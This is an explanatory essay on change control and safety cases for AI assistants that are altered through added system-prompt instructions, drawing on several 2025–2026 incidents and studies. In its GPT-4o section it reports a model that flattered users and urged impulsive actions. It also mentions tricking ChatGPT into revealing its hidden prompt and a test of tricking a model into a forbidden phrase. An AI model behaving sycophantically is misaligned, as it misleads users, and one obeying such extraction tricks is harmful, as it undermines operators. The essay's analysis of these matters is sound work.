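# Change control and safety re-checks for AI systems updated by added instructions

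## Added instructions, safety cases and change control

Companies that run AI assistants keep changing them after release, either by retraining the underlying model or by leaving it unchanged and adding text for it to read before it answers. Either kind of change may make the assistant behave differently from the version the company tested. Engineers in other industries manage changes to tested systems through change control, a procedure that sets out how to propose a change, who assesses and approves it, and how to test it, record it and reverse it if it goes wrong.

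On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its AI programming assistant, to make it less wordy. The instruction told the assistant to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a step in which the assistant runs a command or opens a file) and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. Users were by then complaining that the assistant had got worse, for what turned out to be several reasons. Engineers investigating the complaints removed one instruction at a time and measured what changed, a method called ablation, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

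One of the models that lost 3%, Opus 4.7, was released on the same day the line was added. The other, Opus 4.6, had been in the product since February. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog entry on Anthropic's account, the problem was in the software around the models, not the models themselves. The quality of the assistant's work fell, and Anthropic reported no safety failure. But tests for dangerous behaviour, like tests of coding skill, only measure the assistant with the prompt it had on the day of the test.

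### What the model is and what it reads

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Retraining means any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, which is a further and usually shorter round of training on selected examples. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

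The context is all the text the model reads before it produces an output. Even when a user types only one question, the context usually also includes instructions that the operator, the company that runs the assistant, has placed before the user's first message. Those instructions are the system prompt. The system prompt in Claude's apps, which Anthropic updates periodically, supplies recent information, such as Anthropic's current models and products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. An added instruction is new text that someone places in the context to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

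A model with weights *w* and context *c* gives each possible output *y* a probability *p*(*y* | *c*, *w*). Retraining changes *w*, but an added instruction can shift these probabilities by changing only *c*.

Several different assistants can therefore use the same weights. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. Anthropic also publishes only one version of the current core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. So a researcher who tests the model through the API is not testing exactly what an app user talks to, and may be unable to read the instructions that differ.

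The assembled prompt is the full text that reaches the model. Software builds it by joining the system prompt to the messages so far, descriptions of the available tools and any memory of earlier conversations, so it can change without anyone editing an instruction. On 26 March 2026, for example, Anthropic shipped an update that should have cleared the assistant's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. The assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The update had passed several human and automated code reviews, and reading only the system prompt would not have revealed the problem, because the system prompt had not changed.

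The idea of changing a program by telling it something is much older than language models. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, proposed a program called the advice taker. Its behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", by someone who needed little knowledge of its workings. The advice taker would hold sentences in a formal language and deduce what followed from them. McCarthy contrasted it with Samuel's checkers program, which improved by adjusting the weights of factors in a board position and could not discover anything as abstract as a strategic principle. At the conference, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless stored facts would pick out the ones relevant to its problem. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the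 conceptual difficulties already arose in small examples and that solving them there would make the rest easy. Language models now take instructions in ordinary sentences, but not by the kind of deduction McCarthy had in mind. Anthropic's engineers could not deduce that a 25-word limit between tool calls would lead to worse code, and had to find the connection by experiment.

### A safety case in miniature

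A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Whether a system prompt counts as part of the system or part of its environment, a safety case written for one prompt does not automatically cover another.

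*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists what a safety case needs: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. An invented example shows how these fit together. A maker of household cleaning products puts a chat assistant on its website, and its safety staff write the following case.

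| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for answering adult customers' questions about the company's products. |
| First sub-claim | It does not advise customers to combine products that give off toxic gas together. |
| Evidence | Testers asked 2,000 questions about combining products and tried to trick the assistant in 400 of them. No answer recommended a dangerous mixture. |
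| Second sub-claim | When a customer reports swallowing or inhaling a product, the first reply gives the poison centre's phone number. |
| Evidence | Testers sent 500 such reports. All 500 first replies gave the number. |
| Conditions of use | The company's own website, in English; one named model version; the system prompt of 1 March; no access to customer accounts or other tools. |

The argument links the sub-claims to the top claim. Here, the argument might be that the staff reviewed years of complaint records and found no other way a chat could contribute to a serious injury. If a reviewer thinks of another way, the top claim is no longer supported, even though every test result is still valid.

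A system that passes 500 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a system that failed that often would have a 5% chance of passing all 500. This limit applies only to reports like the ones the testers wrote, sent to the system that the conditions describe.

Developers of the most capable models do not yet have complete cases of this kind. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to write robust arguments that such systems are safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) still treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In practice, companies often have a looser collection of test results and policies. A new instruction raises the same problem for that collection, but without a written argument it is harder to see which results supported which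 claim.

### The steps of change control

The standard steps for change control come from ordinary computing. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (October 2019 version), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets them out for US federal systems. The guide is about information security and predates today's chat assistants, so applying its steps to a line in a system prompt is an adaptation that NIST doesn't prescribe. Suppose the cleaning company's marketing staff find the assistant long-winded and want to add the line "Keep every reply under 40 words."

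1. Baseline. The company already has on record the version of the whole system to which its safety evidence applies. NIST defines a baseline as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they may change only through change control. For an assistant it would have to include the model version, the text of the system prompt, the software that assembles the full prompt, and the settings.
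2. Proposal. The marketing staff ask for the change in writing, with the exact wording and the reason for it.
3. Impact analysis. Someone who knows the safety case traces the change to the claims and evidence it may invalidate. A limit of 40 words could plausibly squeeze out the poison centre's number.
4. Approval. A named person or board decides whether the change may go ahead, and on what conditions.
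5. Test. Staff carry out re-checks, meaning renewed tests or reviews of the safety claims in doubt. They also run regression tests, which compare the changed system with the baseline to find behaviour that got worse.
6. Release. Authorised staff put the line into the live system and then verify that it arrived as intended. NIST does not count a change as finished until someone has confirmed this, since a harmless change can do damage when staff install it wrongly.
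7. Record. The changed system becomes the new baseline. The company files the request, the analysis, the test results and the decision, and keeps the old version.
8. Rollback. If trouble appears, the company returns the live system to an earlier version, which it can do only if it kept one.

The settings belong in the baseline because they can change behaviour too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks before answering. The company had not retrained the model or given it a new instruction, but users soon said the assistant felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

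NIST's sequence puts the test before the approval so that the board has the results when it decides, though the guide lets organisations vary the order. A company that approves first, as in the list, needs to make the approval conditional on the test, because it is deciding without the results.

The guide also lets an organisation exempt some kinds of change or approve them in advance, and in an emergency make the change first and review it as soon as is practical. Being short and easy to read is a poor reason to exempt a prompt edit, because the length limit in Claude Code was both. The procedure also depends on limiting who can edit the live system because, as NIST points out, nothing otherwise prevents someone from bypassing the procedure.

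### Evidence from one version, behaviour from another

The cleaning company's testers sent their 500 poisoning reports to an assistant that had no word limit. Once the limit is in place, customers are using a system that nobody has tested with such reports. It may well behave as before, since a phone number takes up little room, but it may also use its 40 words to tell the customer to open a window and leave the number out. The old results cannot show which will happen, because the testers sampled them from the assistant's response probabilities under the old context.

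Older industries met this problem less often because their systems changed less often. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that traditional safety cases rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and that manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification. AI systems keep changing through retraining, refreshed data and wider access to tools, and such changes "invalidate static evidence". The paper does not list added instructions among these changes, but it argues separately that prompting and tool interfaces shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. Together, these points imply that an added instruction can also invalidate evidence. The paper adds that the owner of an application often rents the model from another company, which may update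 it without notice, so the baseline can change without any change appearing in the owner's records.

How much of a safety case an added instruction puts in doubt depends partly on what the case is based on. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for writing safety cases late, to justify a release, when the traditional assurance practice is to maintain them from the start of development until the system is retired. They compare this with an airliner, which is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Their criticism also applies to added instructions, though they don't spell out how. If the cleaning company's assistant has no connection to customer accounts, no sentence in its prompt can make it leak them, so that part of the case holds however the prompt is reworded. But the 500 poisoning reports are evidence only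 about the assistant's behaviour, which the new line is meant to change.

Repeating every test for every added line would be safe but slow, and companies add lines partly because it is quick. But a company that repeats no tests is assuming that the line does only what its author meant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed, among the questions that still needed research, when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. The cleaning company has to decide which of its 2,500 test questions to ask again before the 40-word limit goes live.

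## How adding an instruction differs from retraining the model

To compare the two kinds of change, we can split the context into the user's request, *x*, and everything else, *c*. If we also replace *w* with the usual symbol θ, the model's probabilities become p_θ(y | c, x).

If the cleaning company fine-tunes its model to give shorter replies, θ becomes θ′. Any of the probabilities may then shift, for any context and request, in every product that runs on the new weights. If the company instead adds "Keep every reply under 40 words" to the system prompt, *c* becomes *c*′ and θ stays the same. The instruction then applies to every conversation on the company's own website, whether the customer is asking about limescale or has swallowed bleach, but it does not affect another company's assistant that uses the same weights.

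Deleting the added instruction turns *c*′ back into *c*, and because the weights θ never changed, the old probabilities return exactly. Retraining can't be undone this way. If a company trains its model to be brief and then trains it to be thorough again, it ends up with a third set of weights and can recover the first set only from a saved copy.

| | Added instruction (*c* becomes *c*′) | Retraining (θ becomes θ′) |
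|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every conversation whose context contains the text, and no others | Every conversation that uses the new weights, whatever the context |
| Speed | The time it takes to write, review and install a text | A training run, then review and installation of the new weights |
| Readability | Anyone with access can read the words, but only tests show their effects | People can read the training data, but can make out little from the weights |
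| Reversibility | Delete the text | Reinstall a saved copy of the old weights |
| Persistence | Lasts while the software keeps putting the text in the context | Lasts until someone changes the weights again |
| Chance of being overridden | Competes with all the other text, including what the user types | Leaves no sentence for a user to contradict, though a clever prompt may still get round it |

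The differences in reach, persistence and reversibility follow from the formula. The differences in speed, readability and the chance of being overridden depend on how companies build and run their systems, and the evidence on them is more mixed.

### Moderation with and without a written policy

Content moderation allows a close comparison because companies have used both methods to decide whether a post breaks a platform's policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the traditional method starts with people labelling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the policy. Engineers then train a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, on those labelled examples. The classifier is trained without the policy's text, so the policy is reflected only in the parameters it learns from the labels, and a platform that changes its policy has to retrain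 the classifier.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, that take a policy as part of their input. A gaming forum can write a policy on cheating, enter it with a post, and get back a label and the reasoning behind it. To change the policy, the forum edits the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the existing model.

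OpenAI first built the method for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. When it releases a new product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. OpenAI reports that it can update a policy this way faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it gives no figure for either. Reading a policy afresh for every item takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total.

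OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow policies they have only just been given. The test puts several policies in the context at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, 43.2%.

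These scores understate how well the models judge individual policies. A model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all of five policies right in only 47% of cases. OpenAI does not state how many policies each test included, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% score. Still, the scores show that all of these models are far from applying a whole rulebook without a mistake.

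The same test gave 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. Both models received the same policies, so the difference of nearly 14 points came from their weights. The effect of an edit to *c* depends on the trained weights θ, and an instruction that works on one model may work less well on its successor.

The fine-tuning also affected other behavior. In one test, the system message forbade a phrase such as "access granted" and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. The fine-tuned 120b model scored 0.807, against 0.912 for the original. In a similar test with a secret password, it did slightly better than the original (1.000 against 0.965). OpenAI does not recommend gpt-oss-safeguard for chatting with the public, where such tricks matter most, and does not know why the model tends to score lower on such tests. Retraining a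 model to read policies can evidently change how reliably it follows an unrelated instruction.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter, then uses Safety Reasoner to check that content against the written policy.

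Several 2026 systems, including AdaGuard and SingGuard, take their policy at run time in the same way. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes its interface as inherited from gpt-oss-safeguard and two other systems. SingGuard's developers trained it on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules (*SingGuard*, 2026). Such training is used because many models recognise dangerous-looking content but give too little weight to the rule they are supposed to apply. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image filters with pictures that one policy allows and another forbids, and found that existing models often spotted the risky content but did not reliably follow the changed policy.

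Training on one fixed policy seems to make this worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and compared their labels with those of various models. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that were flagged. Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on randomly chosen posts. Adding Bluesky's policy to its context raised its score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model that Meta had fine-tuned to make it scored 0.44 with the same policy.

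Much of what a model reads may also go unused. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to name the parts of the policy behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Google's Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules. Many of those rules may not have applied to these posts, and a model's citations are an imperfect guide to what affected its output. Even so, adding a 178th rule is not guaranteed to change any decision. The researchers call it an open question how policy changes affect such models' decisions in practice.

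### A policy read in training and then removed

Some written instructions end up in the weights. In December 2024 OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, a way of training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier methods had used safety policies only to decide which answers to reward, and the model never saw the policies themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out a procedure in which it does:

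1. Train a model to be helpful, without any safety material.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, give the model a request, and record its chain of thought and its answer.
3. Delete the policy from these records.
4. Fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to reason from the policy when the policy is no longer there.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the policy scores the answers.

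OpenAI used the method for its o-series models. In one of its examples, a user sent a coded request for an untraceable way to take payments on a porn site. The o1 model decoded the message, worked through the policy on helping people break the law, even though that policy was not in its context, and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 outperformed GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones.

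The result combines features of both columns of the table. People can read the policy, as they can read a system prompt, and the model often refers to it in its reasoning. But the policy isn't in the assembled prompt, and if OpenAI rewrites a sentence of it, the model behaves as before until someone retrains it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to apply policies in general and left the specific policy in the context, where the operator can change it.

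### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used both kinds of change within two days in April 2025. It rolled out a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

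OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which by its account quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was the quicker remedy, but OpenAI does not say how many hours it took to write or to reach users, so the two cannot be compared exactly. The rollback was also fast for a change of weights, because OpenAI already had the old ones and did not need to train anything.

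OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier of its two accounts, reports the rollback but omits the Sunday edit. It lists better training techniques and system prompts among the next steps.

Willison (2025) published the prompt as it read before and after the edit. Someone had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both versions, since OpenAI did not publish its prompts. The old version told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the old line looked like an obvious cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary measure during the rollback. Outsiders were misled because they could compare the two prompts but not the two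 sets of weights.

The edit also paired the new weights with a new prompt, a combination OpenAI had not tested before the release. Restoring the old weights could have created another untested combination, the old weights with the new prompt. OpenAI does not report which prompt it kept. A company that uses a prompt edit as a stopgap has to decide whether to keep the edit after it restores the old weights, because returning to the baseline also requires restoring the old prompt.

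### When deletion does not restore the old system

Deleting an instruction restores the old response probabilities in new conversations, provided nothing else in the system has changed, but it does not undo what the assistant did while the instruction was in place.

Removing an added instruction may not undo all its effects. Suppose the cleaning company runs the 40-word limit for a week and then removes it. The removal doesn't help a customer who swallowed descaler that week and got a reply without the poison centre's number. If staff copied some of the short replies into the help pages that the assistant consults, those replies are still part of its context. Memory that the assistant stores can have the same effect. The short replies also remain in ongoing conversations, where the model may carry on in the same style. If the company trains the model on the week's conversations, the limit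 may affect θ as well.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which ran on a system prompt asking for a playful and wildly enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to perform the personality well. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the reward for this training favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. However, as mentions of these creatures became more common during training in answers written under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it.

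OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4, its model at the time. They came back in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data, some of it apparently written by earlier models, contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress the creatures, but the tendency to mention them is still in the model's weights. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures.

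Here the reward caused the damage, and the prompt only set the conditions in which the model earned it. But a system prompt can affect a model's weights without a reward like this. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats." and ask it for sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to cats, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and ask the copy, without the system prompt, about its favourite animal. The copy names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

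Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning a copy on the model's outputs gives the copy a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the copy, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank training, which includes LoRA and trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. The effect also did not transfer between different models, and in one model, preferences for some animals, such as giraffes and frogs, did not transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the same restriction in its title, but it also notes that earlier researchers found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through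 OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own assistant's output therefore cannot rely on a search for suspicious words. It needs to know which system prompt was in force when the assistant produced each example, which is a reason to record the dates of every prompt edit, even a brief one.

### Deleting a document or repairing weights

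A model whose weights change while people are using it poses a harder problem. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, so users get the same weights that were tested. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing with use, and the test results would describe an earlier version of the model.

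The essay's example is CodeBot, an invented programming assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Users object, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. The same weights hold its skills and its safety training, so learning can weaken either.

According to the essay, someone can delete a harmful document that an assistant looks up, but if a model has learned something harmful, someone would have to "surgically modify" its weights, "and we don't know how to do this reliably." This contrast holds for future answers, though deleting a document has the same limits as deleting an instruction. The essay also overstates how long an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid. It claims that CodeBot's evaluation is valid until the next version as long as the weights don't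 change through use, but a new line in CodeBot's prompt could make the evaluation out of date as soon as the line is added.

A company can also replace bad weights with an earlier version instead of repairing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Continual learning makes this harder, because the company would need to have saved copies along the way, find the last one saved before the problem began, and give up everything useful the model had learned since.

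Retraining is not always slower than adding an instruction. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, says it turns users' interactions with its Composer model into training signals and produces a retrained version as often as every five hours. This is close to continual learning, which the essay describes as still some way off at scale for the most capable models. Each version is a fixed set of weights that Cursor could test before release, if the tests fit into five hours. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its 25-word limit, and a five-hour cycle could have produced about a hundred new sets of weights in that time.

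Researchers have also begun to edit weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes results from MIT in which GPT-6 Astra read the raw weights of small networks, reported what each had been trained to do, and removed a fault from a small language model by changing its weights. This is a start on the repair that the Oxford essay described as out of reach, but only on small models.

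Reading the weights alone has also failed at a task much like the one OpenAI faced in 2025. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that in the original experiments a model could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It succeeded once it could see their attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on as it runs. The paper also warns that an edit that improves a test score may have come from trial and error rather than an understanding of the network.

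### Whether reading is a temporary weight change

Some mathematical work seems to blur the distinction between the context *c* and the weights θ. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that context affects a model in a way equivalent to a small change in its weights.

Language models are built from layers, and in each layer a stage called attention first gathers information from the context into a list of numbers, *a*, for the word fragment in hand. The next stage multiplies *a* by a table of weights, *W*. An added instruction changes what attention gathers, so that the list becomes *a* + *d* and the product becomes *W*(*a* + *d*). Without the instruction, the layer would get the same product from *a* alone if its weights were *W* + Δ*W*, where

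Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

because multiplying this Δ*W* by *a* gives exactly *Wd*, the missing part.

For example, let *W*, *a* and *d* be single numbers, with *W* = 2, *a* = 3 and *d* = 1. With the instruction, the product is 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Without it, a weight of 2⅔ would also give 8, so the instruction has the same effect as adding ⅔ to the weight. For the next word fragment, let *a* = 6, with *d* still 1. The product with the instruction is then 2 × (6 + 1) = 14, and the equivalent change is only ⅓. Keeping the earlier change of ⅔ would give 16 instead of 14.

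Complete models need some further terms and a separate calculation for each layer. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer network trained on simple numerical problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to current model designs. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With altered weights and no prompt, the model produced almost exactly the same probabilities, but the researchers had to recalculate the alteration for every token in the forecast.

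The computer never carries out the equivalent weight change when it runs a prompt normally, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. *W* stays the same throughout, so there is nothing to undo once the instruction is removed from the context. The equivalence also holds for any text, including an instruction that the model disregards, so it does not help predict whether a new instruction will be safe.

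The weight change equivalent to an instruction differs from one fragment of text to the next, so no single fixed change can in general reproduce the instruction exactly. This matters to a company that wants to move a well-tested instruction out of the prompt and into the weights, for instance so that the model doesn't have to process it every time. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tried something similar with examples instead of instructions. They had leading models edit a small model's weights so that it could do simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, without the sixteen examples it would otherwise need in its prompt.

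The edits worked on the prompt format that the editing models had seen. In the runs that finished, edits by one of these models, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 88.5% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for examples in the prompt and 86.5% to 88.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Skianis and Likas then rephrased the prompt as a question and answer. The small model still scored 89% with examples in the prompt, but its accuracy fell to 48% with one form of fine-tuning and to 13% with Claude's edits. When the researchers showed the editing models four wordings and asked for edits that worked on all of them, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

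## How an added instruction affects the instructions already there

Each part of a model's answer depends on everything in the context, so a new instruction can change how the model applies the old ones even if their wording stays the same. Under the cleaning company's 40-word limit, for instance, everything the other instructions require in a reply has to fit into those 40 words.

### Counting the pairs

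A prompt with *n* instructions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can interact, so 30 instructions make 435 pairs. Adding another instruction creates 30 new pairs for a reviewer to check. Three instructions can also conflict when no two of them do, and 30 instructions make 4,060 groups of three. For example, a prompt could limit replies to 40 words and require both a phone number and a legal disclaimer, but a reply that short may have room for only one of them.

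Small failure rates add up even if the instructions don't interact. Suppose a model follows each of 30 instructions 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then follows all 30 in about 55% of its answers (0.98³⁰).

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If each of the 30 instructions is followed in 98% of answers, the share of answers that follow all of them could be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It would be 98% if all the failures fell in the same answers, and 40% if no two ever did, because 30 separate shares of 2% add up to 60%. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that rules about the same feature of an answer tend to fail together, which raises the share. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number. Rules that contradict each other lower the share,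 because no answer can follow both.

Some instructions are also harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on one instruction at a time. GPT-4o followed the instruction about the number of sentences 73% of the time and the instruction to add a title every time.

### Conclusions that a new premise withdraws

In most systems of logic, a new premise cannot undo a conclusion. Whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. *Non-monotonic inference* (2005), an encyclopedia entry, calls this property monotonicity. Much everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that further information can withdraw a conclusion even though all the original premises still stand. Suppose the cleaning company wants customers to use its contact form instead of telephoning:

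1. In tests, the assistant gave the poison centre's number to every customer who reported swallowing a product.
2. This customer reports swallowing descaler, so the reply will contain the number.
3. Since the tests, the company has added the line "Never give out phone numbers", so the reply may not contain it.

The first line is as true as ever, but it no longer supports the conclusion in the second.

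The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes how we infer from "X is an A" and "most As are Bs" that X is a B, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that X is an unusual A. For example, most people can safely eat peanuts, so we infer that a particular person can, until we learn that they have a peanut allergy. A test result supports the same kind of inference. The testers estimated p_θ(safe | c, x), the chance of a safe reply under the old instructions. After the edit, the relevant chance is p_θ(safe | c′, x), and no law of probability connects the two.

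To apply the old result to the updated system, the company must also assume that the new line doesn't change replies about poisoning. That is easy to believe if the line is about how to spell the company's name, but plainly doubtful if it bans phone numbers. The 500 old replies are not evidence for the assumption in either case, because they were all produced without the new line.

Contradictory instructions are another difficulty, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The encyclopedia describes a more cautious approach, using the largest sets of statements that are consistent with one another. If one instruction requires the poison centre's number and another forbids all numbers, there are two such sets, each leaving out one of the instructions, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. The designers of rule-based programs therefore had to decide in advance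 which rule would take precedence.

### XCON's 6,200 rules

One of those programs, R1 (later called XCON), provides a good record of what happens when people keep adding rules. It checked customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and produced diagrams of how everything fitted together. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with an IF part that listed conditions and a THEN part that gave an action. When several rules applied at once, the program generally chose the one that matched more of the facts, on the assumption that that rule covered a special case.

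The first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules. By the end of September there were about 750, according to *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981). McDermott, who designed the system, was surprised that special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. But once the experts had explained what they knew, he found that knowledge straightforward to add, because each rule defined the situations in which it applied.

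Five years later, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, put the total at about 3,500 rules and the effort at more than 50 person-years. Just under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to what the program knew, and about 35% dealt with new types of computer. Others gave it additional tasks, such as laying out cables. Correcting a mistake sometimes meant redesigning a whole set of rules because they interacted with earlier ones. The program handled over 97% of orders for one family of computers, and Bobrow and colleagues considered it well worth the money, but it was still expensive to maintain.

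By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Its performance was satisfactory, but Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new programming language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

That many rules make more than 19 million pairs, though most of these could never interact because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. Nothing similar keeps the lines of a system prompt from interacting. A language model processes every line of its prompt for every answer, whereas an XCON rule did nothing unless its conditions were met. XCON also had a fixed, written method of choosing between rules, while a language model acquires its method in training, and nobody can look it up.

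The comparison is also unfair to language models because a model can often infer what an instruction is for and handle a case its author forgot, whereas XCON needed another rule. Digital's trouble was with changing the program, not with its output, so XCON is good evidence that a growing set of rules becomes expensive to maintain, but not of how often a language model will break one.

### How many instructions models follow at once

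The best-known experiment on this is already dated. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models also did noticeably worse on those near the end of the list, so an instruction's position could matter as well as its content.

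Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a May 2026 rerun of the test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found that current models included every word on a list of 500, so it had to build a list of 10,000 to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, except for one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000.

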